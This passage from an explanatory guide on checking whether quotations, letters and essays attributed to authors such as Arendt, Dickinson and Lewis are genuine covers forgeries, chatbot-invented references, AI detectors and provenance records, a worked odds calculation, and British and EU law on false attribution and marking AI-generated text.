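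He did not identify the first person to post it, whom he calls an "anonymous influencer", so he searched Arendt's own words for the passages it most resembled. The closest was in a 1973 interview with Roger Errera, the last she gave in public. The table shows it beside the viral version.

| Viral version | Closest words in the interview |
|---|---|
| lying "is not aimed at making the people believe a lie" | "the consequence is not that you believe the lies" |
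| "no one believes anything anymore" | "nobody believes anything any longer" |
| such a people "cannot distinguish between right and wrong" | none |
| "deprived of the power to think and judge" | deprived of "its capacity to think and to judge" |
| "completely subjected to the rule of lies" | none |
| "you can do whatever you want" | "you can then do what you please" |

Four of the six parts follow the interview in the same order, too close a match to be a coincidence. The other two have no counterpart in the interview. Berkowitz also quotes the essay "Truth and Politics", in which Arendt argues that constant lying destroys the sense by which people find their bearings in the real world. This resembles the third row, but it concerns telling truth from falsehood, not right from wrong.

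The viral version in the first row also changes Arendt's meaning. In the interview, general disbelief is a consequence of lying. A lying government has to keep rewriting its own history, so people hear many lies instead of one and stop believing anything. In the viral version, disbelief is the purpose of the lying. Arendt came nearer to that in *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, where she wrote that totalitarian leaders counted on their followers' cynicism. But those followers respond to exposed lies by admiring the leaders' cleverness, which matches neither version.

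The passage is therefore mostly a paraphrase, with two additions and an altered claim. By O'Flaherty's standards, much of it is "almost Arendt". The blogger at Lawyers, Guns & Money compared it with *The Origins of Totalitarianism* and concluded that Arendt never said it. The blogger was right about the exact words but missed the closer source. Someone who searches only an author's books can easily miss interviews, letters and lectures.

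Berkowitz thinks the likely motive was to simplify, since Arendt's sentences are long and meandering. He has no evidence about how the rewriting happened. Someone could have condensed the interview or translated it out of English and back, or a chatbot could have produced the line when asked for Arendt's views on lying. Any of these would give the same ideas in smoother words. Tracing the quotation to its source shows what Arendt said, which is enough to correct it, but not who or what changed it.

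A careful person can also copy an altered quotation from a respectable source. *Vita Activa*, a documentary about Arendt by Ada Ushpiz, shows more than thirty long quotations on screen, and Berkowitz found that Ushpiz had changed nearly every one. She replaced "fortuitousness" with "random nature", for example. He concedes that many of the changes were stylistic, but argues that silent rewriting teaches people to treat an author's words as optional. It also makes checking harder, because a search for the altered wording finds nothing in Arendt's books, and a real passage can look invented.

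### Editions, catalogues and societies

When a text has no citation, the checker searches the author's collected works and then a bibliography, which lists everything the author is known to have published, including pieces in forgotten magazines. Together, these can nearly settle whether the author published the text. If someone claims that Woolf published an essay in a particular journal in 1925, the checker can look in that journal.

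Tracing an unpublished letter requires searching archive catalogues, which record which library holds which papers. A catalogue entry is good evidence that a document exists, though the checker still has to see the document or a scan. The lack of an entry is much weaker evidence that a letter doesn't exist, since many catalogues describe a whole folder of letters in one line.

The author's estate or a scholarly society may already have traced the text. The C.S. Lewis Foundation lists the quotations that people ask about most, with the probable source of each. It cautions that its denials hold only "as far as the evidence goes", and that older sources may exist. The list also has small errors. It spells George MacDonald's name "McDonald" and gives Howard's first name as Rich, where Christianity Today has Rick. A society's answer is therefore better used to find the source than to replace it.

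### The physical manuscript

Someone checking a claimed manuscript can examine its paper, ink and handwriting as well as its words. Mark Hofmann's forgery of an Emily Dickinson poem shows the risk of relying on that physical evidence.

In May 1997 Daniel Lombardo, a curator at the Jones Library in Emily Dickinson's home town of Amherst, Massachusetts, saw an unpublished poem of hers in a Sotheby's auction catalogue. Worrall's *Emily Dickinson Goes to Las Vegas* describes how Lombardo compared the handwriting with manuscripts he had and thought it looked right. The paper was embossed with the word "Congress", and Dickinson had used Congress paper in 1871 and 1874. The poem was in pencil, which she was using more often by then.

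The poem, about the mystery of God and the pleasures of winter sun, reminded Lombardo a little of a greetings card. But someone had written "Aunt Emily" on the back, so he supposed that Dickinson had written it for a child. Ralph Franklin of Yale, the leading expert on her manuscripts, was already planning to include it in his new edition of her poems. According to The Washington Times (2002), Lombardo remembered Franklin pounding the table and insisting that nobody could know so many small details of her handwriting. Franklin also warned him that people had forged Vermeer and van Gogh.

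Lombardo raised the money in a few days, and the library bought the poem on 3 June for $24,150. At least two Dickinson scholars who heard his appeal had doubts but did not voice them. One of them, Juhasz, thought that if Dickinson had written it, "it was a bad day". The weakness of the evidence from style was that every poet sometimes writes badly.

Lombardo then prepared an exhibition and wanted to know who had written "Aunt Emily". The handwriting did not match that of Dickinson's niece or nephew. Sotheby's would not name the seller, and told him only that a collector had bought the poem from a Midwestern dealer who had since died. Franklin suggested that he call Brent Ashworth, a collector in Utah. Ashworth said that more than ten years earlier, Hofmann had offered him an unpublished Dickinson manuscript for $10,000, and he believed it was the same one. Hofmann had sold forged documents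 about early Mormon history in the 1980s and was serving a life sentence for two murders he committed to avoid being caught.

Deseret News' *Original Dickinson poem is another Hofmann forgery* (1997) reports how library investigators traced the poem to Hofmann. They found a book in which he had supposedly admitted to forging a Dickinson poem and later seeing it published as a discovery, and a 1986 guide to collecting historical documents with a photograph of such a poem. Lombardo studied the photograph under magnification and concluded that it showed the library's poem. The poem had therefore been in print for eleven years before the auction. A search for its earliest appearance might have turned up the guide before the sale, though that alone would not have exposed Hofmann.

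After the exposure, a senior vice president at Sotheby's still praised the paper, the pencil, the handwriting and the literary tone. His praise was justified, but none of these features showed that Dickinson had written the poem. Paper from the wrong period can prove a forgery, but paper from the right period can't prove authenticity, because a forger can obtain it. Laboratory tests can also expose a forgery without being able to prove that a document is genuine. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *Hofmann Forgeries* notes that forensic experts found artificially aged ink on his documents, but the Dickinson poem was in pencil, so that test could not have caught it.

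A forger can also invent a text's history. Hofmann claimed to have bought a seventeenth-century Bible from a man who had bought it from a granddaughter of a sister of Joseph Smith, the founder of the Mormon church. He then let a curator find the forged sheet hidden inside. A checker has to confirm each owner separately, from sale records, letters or people like Ashworth who had no part in the sale.

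Language models make it easier to fake the text of a lost letter, but a forger still needs paper of the right age and a consistent imitation of the author's handwriting to produce the manuscript. If someone describes a manuscript but will not let anyone see it, that is a good reason to doubt the text.

### Anachronisms

A text that mentions an event after its supposed author's death cannot be by that author. Vocabulary is less decisive. A popular quotation attributed to Lewis compares recovering from a painful experience to crossing monkey bars, and O'Flaherty points out that the words "monkey bars" appear nowhere in Lewis's published writings. This is some evidence against the attribution, particularly as British people usually say "climbing frame", but plenty of ordinary words may be missing from any author's books. The fact that an inspirational anthology printed the line as "Author Unknown"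 is stronger evidence.

An author's known opinions are the weakest of the three kinds of evidence. Lewis supposedly said that children are not a distraction from more important work but are the most important work. His views on children don't settle whether he said it. Early in life he told his friend Arthur Greeves that he did not like children, but he later wrote the Narnia books and answered children's letters about them. O'Flaherty did not have to decide what Lewis felt, because a man named John Trainer confirmed in 2012 that he had coined the sentence. The Dennett experiment also supports caution, since most of the experts rejected his real answer about robots in favour of answers that sounded more like his published views.

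### Invented references

All of these checks are harder when the references themselves are false. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to publications that do not exist. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one such reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

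The program checked 97.1 million references and counted as fabricated any it could not find in the databases it searched. It counted a real paper with the wrong identifying number as an error, not a fabrication. According to the team's account, reproduced in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries, from which the team estimated that 91 per cent of the references the program flagged were fabricated. The team did not estimate how many fabricated references the program missed, so the true figures could be higher.

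Practical Neurology notes that the audit could not determine the cause. Fraudulent paper-writing businesses existed before chatbots, but the sharpest increase began in mid-2024, when AI writing tools were spreading. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* adds that in earlier studies, language models invented 30 to 69 per cent of the biomedical references they produced.

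The 4,046 fabricated references amount to about one in 24,000, but a reference attached to a doubtful quotation is far more likely to be invented than one picked at random. The audit also covered only biomedicine, where other researchers have strong reasons to look up a source. Leiter Reports' *Frequency of fabricated references (probably AI generated) in biomedical papers* remarks that fake citations in philosophy papers won't get people killed, which may mean that fewer people check them.

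Invented archival records are harder to disprove than invented books, because a published book leaves copies and catalogue entries in many libraries, while a letter may exist only in one box. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which runs a large historical archive, warns in its *Important notice* that chatbots invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even whole platforms, and that they cannot indicate that no information exists. The last claim is too strong, since a chatbot that searches the web can report finding nothing, but it may still invent a catalogue number when no real record exists. beSpacific's *Librarians Aren't Hiding Secret Books From You That Only AI Knows About* quotes Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia, which estimates that ChatGPT writes 15 per cent of the reference questions it receives by email. Some cite records that don't exist, and Falls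 says it is "much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist" than to deal with a fake book.

A chatbot's answer or a search result is therefore only a lead to a source. Ten websites that copied Goodwin's supposed Scruton quotation from one another would be no better evidence than the first one alone. The checker has to keep looking until they find a page, a scan or an archive box that another person could open.

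### Signed records of origin

An archive could attach a verifiable record to its scans, using the technical standard published by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA, 2026). A program collects statements about a file, such as what device made it, when, and what edits followed. It adds a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that no longer matches if anyone alters them. It then signs the bundle with the archive's secret key, and a reader's software can check both the signature and the hash.

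If a library signs its scan of a letter by Arendt, anyone who downloads the file can confirm that it came from the library and that nobody has changed it since. The signature doesn't show that Arendt wrote the letter. The standard bases trust on the signer's identity and, by design, does not assess whether the signed statements are good or bad. Had the standard existed in 1997, the Jones Library could have issued a valid record for its scan of Hofmann's forged poem.

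Libraries are still working out how to use the system. The Library of Congress set up a group to explore it in January 2025 (Potter, Brador and Murray, 2025, *New Community of Practice for Exploring Content Provenance and Authenticity*). A white paper that followed, *Call to Action CAP for LAMs* (2026), lists infrastructure, ethics, privacy and the speed of AI development among the difficulties.

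Plain text is harder to sign than a photograph, because a copied paragraph has no file to carry the record. In December 2025, version 2.3 of the standard added a method that hides the whole record in invisible characters among the visible words, where it can survive copying and pasting. Unicode, the system that gives every character a number, includes 256 invisible "variation selectors", which normally choose between forms of the character before them. The method uses one selector for each of the 256 possible values of a byte. A record of 5,000 bytes would therefore add at least 5,000 invisible characters to a quotation that might have 100 visible ones.

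Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text*, object that this method breaks Unicode's rules for the characters it uses. They suspect that European legal requirements to mark generated text hastened the scheme. When the Unicode committee discussed it that month, members also raised concerns about fragility and security, and recommended a formal link with C2PA (Unicode Consortium, *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 186*, 2026). C2PA has kept the method, and version 2.4 has separate methods for plain text, structured text and web pages (*Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*). Developers are supposed to use the plain-text method only where no other is feasible, according to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation for a program that implements it.

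The standard now covers plain text, but the record disappears if someone retypes the passage, posts a screenshot or uses a website that strips unusual characters. A missing record, like a missing watermark, doesn't help a checker, because nearly all genuine letters by dead authors and nearly all fakes lack one.

### What an empty search proves

Real manuscripts do turn up. Worrall mentions that scholars had found some "new" Dickinson poems inside her letters in the years before the auction, though a discovery like the one Sotheby's advertised was extremely rare. Private owners hold uncatalogued papers, and auction houses keep sellers' names confidential.

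Failing to find a text is stronger evidence that it is fake when a search would probably have found a genuine one. Suppose that a thorough search would find 95 per cent of the sentences in Lewis's published books, and would never find an invented one. If a sentence supposedly from one of those books doesn't turn up, that result is twenty times as likely for a fake sentence as for a genuine one (1/0.05). Now suppose that catalogues list 40 per cent of the letters he wrote. A letter's absence is then only about 1.7 times as likely if it is fake (1/0.6), which is weak evidence. These percentages are invented, but searches do cover his books better than his letters, so a forger gains by claiming to have found a private letter instead of a lost page of *The Screwtape Letters*.

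A genuine letter may have left other traces, however. The recipient's papers may contain the envelope, the letter Lewis was answering or a later reply that mentions his. The owner should also be able to explain where the letter has been since. If the supposed recipient's papers survive in good order and show no correspondence with Lewis, that is much stronger evidence against the letter than its absence from the catalogue of Lewis's papers.

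## Combining the evidence in a worked case

A checker often finds conflicting evidence, such as when a detector does not flag a text as AI-generated but the text appears in no catalogue. Suppose that a 900-word "unpublished essay" by a philosopher who died in 1975 appears on a website, with no archive reference and no account of where it has been for fifty years. This case is invented, as are all numbers in it that do not come from a named study.

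### Odds and likelihood ratios

Forensic linguists, who compare texts for police and courts, weigh a finding by its likelihood ratio, the measure that Mosteller and Wallace used on the *Federalist*. Ishihara, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison*, describe how it works for disputed documents. For the essay, it is

likelihood ratio = P(finding, if the philosopher wrote it) / P(finding, if someone or something else did)

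where P means probability. The top of the fraction measures how similar the essay is to the philosopher's work, and the bottom measures how typical that similarity would be of other sources. A close match counts for little if many other writers, or a good imitation, would match as closely. A ratio of 1 means that the finding is no help.

The ratio updates whatever odds the checker started with:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

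Prior odds are the odds before the finding, and posterior odds are the odds after it. In court, an expert should supply only the likelihood ratio, because the expert doesn't know what the judge or jury already believes and shouldn't decide the verdict. Fact-checkers have no jury, so they have to choose the prior odds as well, and should publish them.

Prior odds of 99 to 1 against the essay's authenticity are reasonable. Suppose that nine in ten supposedly new essays posted under the philosopher's name are fake, which gives odds of 9 to 1 before considering the missing reference. People who find a real essay have good reason to say where they found it, such as in a library box or a relative's desk, because that makes the find credible. Suppose that only 5 per cent of genuine finds appear without such details, compared with 55 per cent of fakes (the other forgers invent a history). The missing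 reference is then eleven times as likely for a fake, which raises the odds to 9 × 11, or 99 to 1. These odds already include the missing reference, so it should not be counted again later.

Another checker might start at 30 to 1 or 300 to 1. All the odds below would then change in proportion.

### A clean detector result

The checker runs the essay through Pangram, which labels it human. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment with trained writers, Pangram passed 3 per cent of prompted imitations and 97 per cent of fine-tuned ones, and flagged no human text. A genuine essay would therefore almost certainly pass. If half of forgers fine-tune a model, the chance that a fake passes is (0.5 × 0.03) + (0.5 × 0.97), or 0.5. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.5, or 2, in favour of the essay being genuine, and the odds against authenticity fall only from 99 to 1 to about 50 to 1. If no forger fine-tunes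 a model, the ratio is 1/0.03, or about 33, and the odds fall to about 3 to 1.

The table shows how the odds depend on the share of fine-tuned fakes. The last column assumes that people write a fifth of all fakes without AI, and that the detector passes all of those.

| Share of machine-made fakes that are fine-tuned | Machine-made fakes that pass | Odds against the essay | Odds if people write a fifth of fakes |
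|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 3 to 1 | 22 to 1 |
| One in ten | 12% | 12 to 1 | 30 to 1 |
| Half | 50% | 50 to 1 | 59 to 1 |
| All | 97% | 96 to 1 | 97 to 1 |

Gupta and Ishihara expect wrongdoers to prefer cheap, simple methods that need little expertise, which would make the upper rows more likely. That assumption is sensible for someone sending fraudulent emails, but less safe for a forger who hopes to impress scholars with a lost essay and can fine-tune a model for less than $100. Nobody seems to have surveyed forgers, so the checker has to guess the share, and the odds change about thirtyfold depending on that guess.

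Human forgers also limit how much a clean result can lower the odds of forgery. If they write a fifth of all fakes, even a perfect AI detector passes that fifth, so a clean result can't reduce the odds by more than a factor of five.

The published rates are uncertain too. The 3 per cent of prompted imitations that passed amounts to four or five excerpts out of 150, none longer than 450 words, and the writers they imitated were mostly novelists. If the true figure for a philosopher's essay were 6 per cent, the odds in the first row would be 6 to 1. A detector that flagged no human text out of 150 could still have a false positive rate of up to about 2 per cent. This hardly matters for the essay, because a genuine text would still pass about 98 per cent of the time, but it matters a great deal when the detector flags a text.

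### A flagged letter with a good history

Now suppose a university library holds a letter by the same philosopher, bought from the recipient's family. Someone posts a transcription online, and a detector flags it. If the detector's false positive rate were really zero, the flag would prove that a machine wrote the letter, whatever the library's records showed.

False positive rates vary widely with the detector and the text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran several detectors on web pages from before 2022, where almost any flag would be a mistake. Pangram's commercial version flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages. Pangram's open model flagged 4.5 per cent of English pages and 28.5 per cent of bilingual ones, although the researchers had set its threshold to flag 1 per cent of human text in a benchmark. *Style as a Confound* (2026) reports rates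 on academic writing from 2018 to 2022 that ranged from 0.2 per cent for one detector to nearly 100 per cent for others.

A detector may also flag a genuine letter because a chatbot has lightly edited the transcription. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that Pangram flagged no scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015 in their original form, but 64 per cent after light editing by AI. If one in twenty online transcriptions has been edited in a similar way, a detector would flag about 3 per cent of genuine letters (0.05 × 0.64) for that reason alone.

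If the detector wrongly flags 3 per cent of genuine letters, and 10 of every 10,000 letters with histories as good as this one's are fake, it will flag about 300 of the 9,990 genuine letters. Even on the generous assumption that it also flags all 10 fakes, about 300 of the 310 flagged letters are genuine. The flag therefore lowers the odds that this letter is authentic from 999:1 to about 30:1. The letter is probably genuine, and the flag is more likely to reflect something that happened to the transcription.

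Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, makes the same point about students' essays. Suppose that a detector correctly labels 95 per cent of AI essays and 95 per cent of human ones. If one essay in a hundred is by AI, only about 16 per cent of the detector's flags are correct, but if half the essays are by AI, 95 per cent of its flags are correct. A score such as "98% AI" is therefore the probability that a machine wrote a particular text only if the detector's makers assumed the right proportion of machine-written texts.

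The conclusion would change if Pangram's commercial version still flagged a careful transcription of the library's own scan, and its false positive rate for old letters really were 1 in 10,000. The odds would then be about 10 to 1 against the letter being genuine. The checker should therefore repeat the test on a clean transcription before dismissing the flag, and check whether the low rate holds for other letters of the same period. A library record of these words from 1985 would still rule out a language model as their source.

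### Adding a stylometric test

The checker next runs an authorship verification program, which classifies the essay as the philosopher's. The program's score has to be calibrated before the checker can treat it as a likelihood ratio. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, compare the problem to weather forecasting, where a forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain is well calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of such days. To calibrate the score, the checker runs the program on many pairs of texts whose authors are known and records how often each score occurs for same-author and different-author pairs. Those pairs should resemble the case in length, genre and period. Ishihara and colleagues found that calibrating on pairs that do not match the case, for instance in topic, can mislead a court.

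Such data are scarce for a dead philosopher. Barlow and colleagues partly solve this problem for one program, LambdaG, by adjusting its scores for the length or repetitiveness of the text. The better of the two adjustments beat ordinary calibration in about 45 per cent of tests, so it loses little accuracy, but the checker still needs reference texts by other writers.

Suppose that the program accepts 80 per cent of the philosopher's genuine essays, 5 per cent of prompted imitations and 60 per cent of fine-tuned ones. The last figure is a pure guess. Suppose also that of 1,000 fakes, 900 are prompted, 100 are fine-tuned and none are written by hand.

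The program alone would accept 45 of the prompted fakes and 60 of the fine-tuned ones, or 10.5 per cent of all fakes, so its likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.105, or 7.6. The detector's ratio, from the second row of the table, is about 8.1. Multiplying the two gives 61, which would cut the odds against the essay being genuine from 99 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1. The checker would conclude that the essay has a fair chance of being genuine.

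That answer is wrong, as we can see by following the 1,000 fakes through both tests. The detector passes 27 of the prompted fakes and 97 of the fine-tuned ones. The verification program then accepts about 1 of those 27 and 58 of those 97. About 6 per cent of fakes pass both tests, compared with 80 per cent of genuine essays, so the combined ratio is only about 13 and the odds are about 7 to 1 against the essay being genuine.

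The two tests overlap because most of the fakes that get past the detector are fine-tuned, and fine-tuning also brings their wording closer to the author's. Once the essay has passed the detector, the ratio for the program's acceptance is about 1.7 instead of 7.6. The overlap is probably larger for verification programs such as LUAR, which seem to respond partly to machine writing itself.

Two bad results can also have a single cause, as when a chatbot's translation of a genuine letter both triggers the detector and fails verification. A checker who multiplied the ratios for the two results would count that cause twice.

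Running a second detector can create the same problem. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram's commercial version missed 36 per cent of the machine-written texts that the company's open model had missed, but only 4 per cent of those the open model had caught. They left the commercial version out of their main calculation because including it "would count the same evidence twice". A detector that works on a different principle adds more evidence. Binoculars, a two-model probability test, wrongly flagged human pages independently of the open model, though the two still tended to miss the same machine-written texts.

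Multiplying ratios is correct only when the findings are independent under each explanation. When findings overlap, forensic researchers use a fusion step, in which they learn from cases with known answers how much weight to give each test. Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese*, did this with blog posts by 2,287 people. They combined tests based on features such as function words and commas with tests based on language models, and the fused system separated authors better. Doing the same for the philosopher would require running both tests on many genuine essays and many fakes of each kind. Without those essays, the checker would do better to count only the stronger result. In this example that gives 12 to 1 against, which is closer to the correct 7 to 1 than the 1.6 to 1 from multiplying.

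Documents are a better source of independent evidence. Suppose an archive holds an unpublished letter from 1968 in which the philosopher mentions drafting this essay. Such a mention might turn up for one in five genuine lost essays but only one in a thousand fakes (a forger might have read the letter and written an essay to fit). The likelihood ratio is 200, and neither piece of software could have influenced it. It would turn odds of 7 to 1 against the essay into about 27 to 1 in its favour.

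### Wording the verdict

The clean detector result supports authenticity, yet the essay is very probably fake. Readers who hear that a finding is twice as probable if the essay is genuine can easily take this to mean that the essay is probably genuine, a mistake lawyers and statisticians call the transposed conditional. *Forensic science activities* (2026), the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for England and Wales, gives experts model wording to prevent it. The wording explains that support for one account does not make that account the more likely one, because this also depends on all the other evidence.

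The 2015 guideline from ENFSI, a network of European forensic institutes, asks experts to report the likelihood ratio or a verbal equivalent, consider how different assumed probabilities would change the result, and warn that new information may change the conclusion. SWGDAM, an American working group on DNA evidence, traces the usual verbal scale to the statistician Ian Evett, who in 1987 proposed describing support as limited, moderate, strong or very strong. A clean detector result with a ratio of 2 could hardly count as more than limited support.

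A fact-checker can follow the same rules in ordinary language. For the essay, a fair verdict might read:

> This essay is very probably not by the philosopher. Nobody has produced a manuscript or explained where the text came from. Its style resembles his and an AI detector did not flag it, but a good imitation could pass both tests, and the tests are not fully independent. A manuscript or a record of the essay from his lifetime could change this conclusion.

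The verdict gives the missing history first because it had the largest effect on the odds. It doesn't call the essay AI-generated, since neither test found any sign of that and a person could have written it. If the fact-checker includes numbers, a range such as "between 7 to 1 and 50 to 1 against" is more honest than a single figure, provided that the starting odds and the assumed share of fine-tuned fakes appear next to it.

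The checker should report that the letter is probably genuine, that a detector flagged an online transcription of it, and whether they have compared that transcription with the library's original. A headline reporting only that a detector had rated the letter "98% AI" would correctly describe the software's output but mislead nearly everyone about whether the letter is genuine.

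## Laws and company rules on writing in a real person's name

A fact-checker can declare an essay fake, but forcing someone to withdraw it usually takes a law or a company rule. Most of these laws and rules protect living people, and the few that protect the dead depend heavily on how the publisher presented the text.

### Copyright and style

Copyright protects an author's words but generally not their style. An essay in the manner of Hannah Arendt that contains none of her sentences therefore gives her estate little basis for a copyright claim. But according to the law firm Lewis Silkin, it is not yet clear whether using generative AI to create a book "in the style of" an author infringes that author's copyright.

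One reason for the uncertainty is that fine-tuned models can reproduce long passages from real books, and an estate could sue over such a passage even if the rest of the text was new. British copyright normally lasts until the end of the seventieth year after the author's death. Arendt's therefore lasts until the end of 2045, but Virginia Woolf's expired at the end of 2011 for the books she published in her lifetime, so a fake made from sentences in those books would not infringe copyright. The European pastiche exception matters only when an imitation borrows protected material.

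Copyright is little use against a fake that is entirely new. In 2023, a reader told the American author Jane Friedman that Amazon was selling books under her name that she had not written. Someone had apparently generated them to mimic her style and profit from her reputation. When she reported them, Amazon asked for evidence of a copyright or trade mark, but she had no trade mark in her name and no copyright in the fake books. Amazon removed them only after the case attracted attention on social media and in the press. A dead author's estate would face the same obstacle, because copyright in the real books gives it no rights in the fake ones.

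Lewis Silkin suggests that authors could register their names as trade marks, which would make it easier to get fakes taken down, though this may not be worth the cost for every author. An estate could do the same, and can keep renewing a trade mark long after copyright has expired.

### Britain's right against false attribution

British law has a rule that fits the problem much better. Under section 84 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, people have the right not to have a literary work falsely attributed to them as author. The attribution can be express or implied, so a photograph and a suggestive title might be enough. Some ways of infringing the right require knowledge that the attribution is false.

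| What someone does with the text | Must they know, or have reason to believe, that the attribution is false? |
|---|---|
| Issues copies to the public with the false name on them | No |
| Performs it in public, or communicates it to the public (for example online), as the named person's work | Yes |
| Sells or distributes copies in the course of a business | Yes |

If the devil letter had carried the name of someone this right still protects, a small press that printed it under that name without knowing it was fake would infringe the right, but a Facebook user who shared it in good faith would not. A user who shared the letter again after reading a convincing fact-check probably would. Lewis Silkin applies the same reasoning to online shops, which may become liable if they keep selling a book after its supposed author has told them it is fake.

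The right covers several of the situations in the documented cases. It applies when someone falsely presents a text as an adaptation of a person's work. British law counts translations as adaptations, so a forger could not avoid the right by claiming to have translated a lost Latin letter. It also applies when someone is falsely named as a paper's co-author. The person named can consent, or waive the right in writing, so a celebrity can put their name on a ghostwritten book.

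Section 84 very probably covers machine-written text too. The Act excludes computer-generated works from an author's right to be named and right to object to derogatory treatment of a work, but not from section 84. Section 84 also applies to any literary work, whereas those two rights apply only to works in copyright. This conclusion rests only on the Act's wording, and a court might interpret it differently.

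Invented quotations are harder to classify. The right applies to the whole or any part of a work, so a court could decide that a book containing a made-up quotation falsely attributes part of its text to the person quoted. It could also decide that one sentence is too short to count.

The right ends 20 years after the person's death, which is its greatest weakness. Until then, the author's personal representatives, such as executors, can sue. The table applies the rule to five authors whose names have appeared on words they did not write.

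| Author | Died | Protection ends |
|---|---|---|
| C.S. Lewis | November 1963 | November 1983 |
| Hannah Arendt | December 1975 | December 1995 |
| Friedrich Hayek | March 1992 | March 2012 |
| Roger Scruton | January 2020 | January 2040 |
| Daniel Dennett | April 2024 | April 2044 |

Lewis's protection had therefore expired more than 36 years before the devil letter appeared. Forgers are most likely to choose famous authors who died long ago, and the section no longer protects most of them.

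The right to object to derogatory treatment lasts much longer, for as long as the work is in copyright. It covers additions, deletions and alterations that distort a work or harm its author's reputation. Hayek's estate can object until the end of 2062 if a publisher distorts a passage he wrote, but in 2012 it lost the right to object to a passage he never wrote. This seems backwards from a reader's point of view, since the invented passage is more misleading. The longer right does not help the estates of Lewis or Arendt, because the Act does not give it to authors who died before the Act came into force in 1989.

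### Alan Clark's spoof diary

The leading case on section 84 shows how clear a label has to be. Alan Clark was a Conservative politician whose diaries, published in 1993, were still selling well in 1997. On 27 March that year the London *Evening Standard* began a weekly column called "Alan Clark's Secret Election Diary", with his photograph beside the heading. According to the law report in The Independent, a short introduction explained that the journalist Peter Bradshaw was imagining how Clark might have recorded events, and it printed Bradshaw's name in capitals.

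Clark sued, objecting that the *Standard* had not made it clear that he was not the author. The Irish Times' *Clark wins case over spoof diary using his name* reported that he told the judge he was not trying to stop the newspaper printing parodies of his diaries. The column used places and dates connected with him and referred to things he had really done, and he feared that people might not buy his next volume of diaries. The publisher, Associated Newspapers, replied that the column was too "whimsical and ludicrous" to mislead any ordinary reader.

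In January 1998 Mr Justice Lightman found for Clark on false attribution and on passing off, which means misrepresenting one's goods as someone else's in a way that damages that person's trade. According to the case summary *Alan Kenneth McKenzie Clark v Associated Newspapers Ltd*, the test for passing off was whether the column misled a substantial number of readers more than momentarily. A parody of someone's style could amount to passing off, and breach the Act, even if it clearly named its real writer. The judge thought the column depended on creating some confusion, but not too much, and that it had gone too far. The Independent reported that he also rejected the defence that readers would have avoided the mistake if they had been "more literate, careful, perspicacious, wary or prudent".

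Lightman ordered the newspaper to change how it presented the diary, and to pay damages and Clark's costs. The editor, Max Hastings, promised a special edition of the column headed "Not Alan Clark's Diary", with Clark's eyes blacked out in the photograph. Lightman did not order Bradshaw to stop imitating Clark, so the judgment still allows parody as long as ordinary readers can tell that it is parody.

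This is a demanding standard for the caveats that accompany many AI-generated imitations. Bradshaw's introduction did not meet it, though it was much clearer than the caveat on the "C.S. Lewis Sermons" channel. If Lewis had died in 2010 instead of 1963, his estate would have had a promising case against the channel in Britain.

Clark died in September 1999, so his protection under section 84 ended in September 2019. Passing off has no fixed time limit, but it protects a trade rather than a name as such. A publisher that still sells Clark's diaries might have a claim against a new spoof, but the heirs of an author whose books are out of print probably would not.

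Under English law, an estate cannot sue for defamation over writing falsely attributed to a dead author, because no one can sue for defamation of the dead. A living author did sue in 1913, for both defamation and passing off, after a magazine published a story under his name that a grocer's assistant had written. Lewis Silkin reports that the judge told the jury to find it defamatory if readers would think the author "a mere commonplace scribbler". The New York statute that Angwin cites against Grammarly's owner also protects only the living.

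### The European duty to mark AI text

The EU's AI Act covers whether a machine produced a text, regardless of whose name is on it. Article 50(2) requires the providers of AI systems, roughly the companies that put them on the market, to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. Providers can do this with the watermarks and signed records described earlier.

A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus changed the starting date in 2026. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to *You Talkin' to Me?* by the law firm Ropes & Gray. It came into force on 27 July, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. Systems that reached the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that day. Older systems had until 2 December 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green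 light* (2026) explains. Both dates have now passed, so the duty covers older chatbots as well as new ones.

Providers need not mark output when the software only helps with standard editing or does not substantially change what the user put in. Software that corrects the spelling in a transcription of a real letter would therefore probably not add a mark, which would make the letter look generated. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, content already in circulation before 2 August does not have to be marked either, although the European Commission recommends marking it where technically feasible. The fake lectures and quotations of 2024 and 2025 can therefore stay unmarked.

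A separate duty falls on deployers, the people and organisations that use AI systems professionally. They have to disclose that a text is machine-generated if they publish it to inform the public about matters of public interest. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, notes that the extra months for older systems did not apply to these other transparency duties. A newspaper that printed a generated "prophecy" by Lewis about a pandemic would probably have to disclose its origin, but a publisher of a generated essay by Woolf on the pleasures of walking might not. The duty also doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Someone who posts on Facebook for private reasons isn't a deployer.

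The Act therefore helps most when someone generates a fake with a compliant chatbot and posts it unchanged. The mark also appears on honest pastiche, so it is not evidence of intent to deceive.

### Anthropic's rules for users

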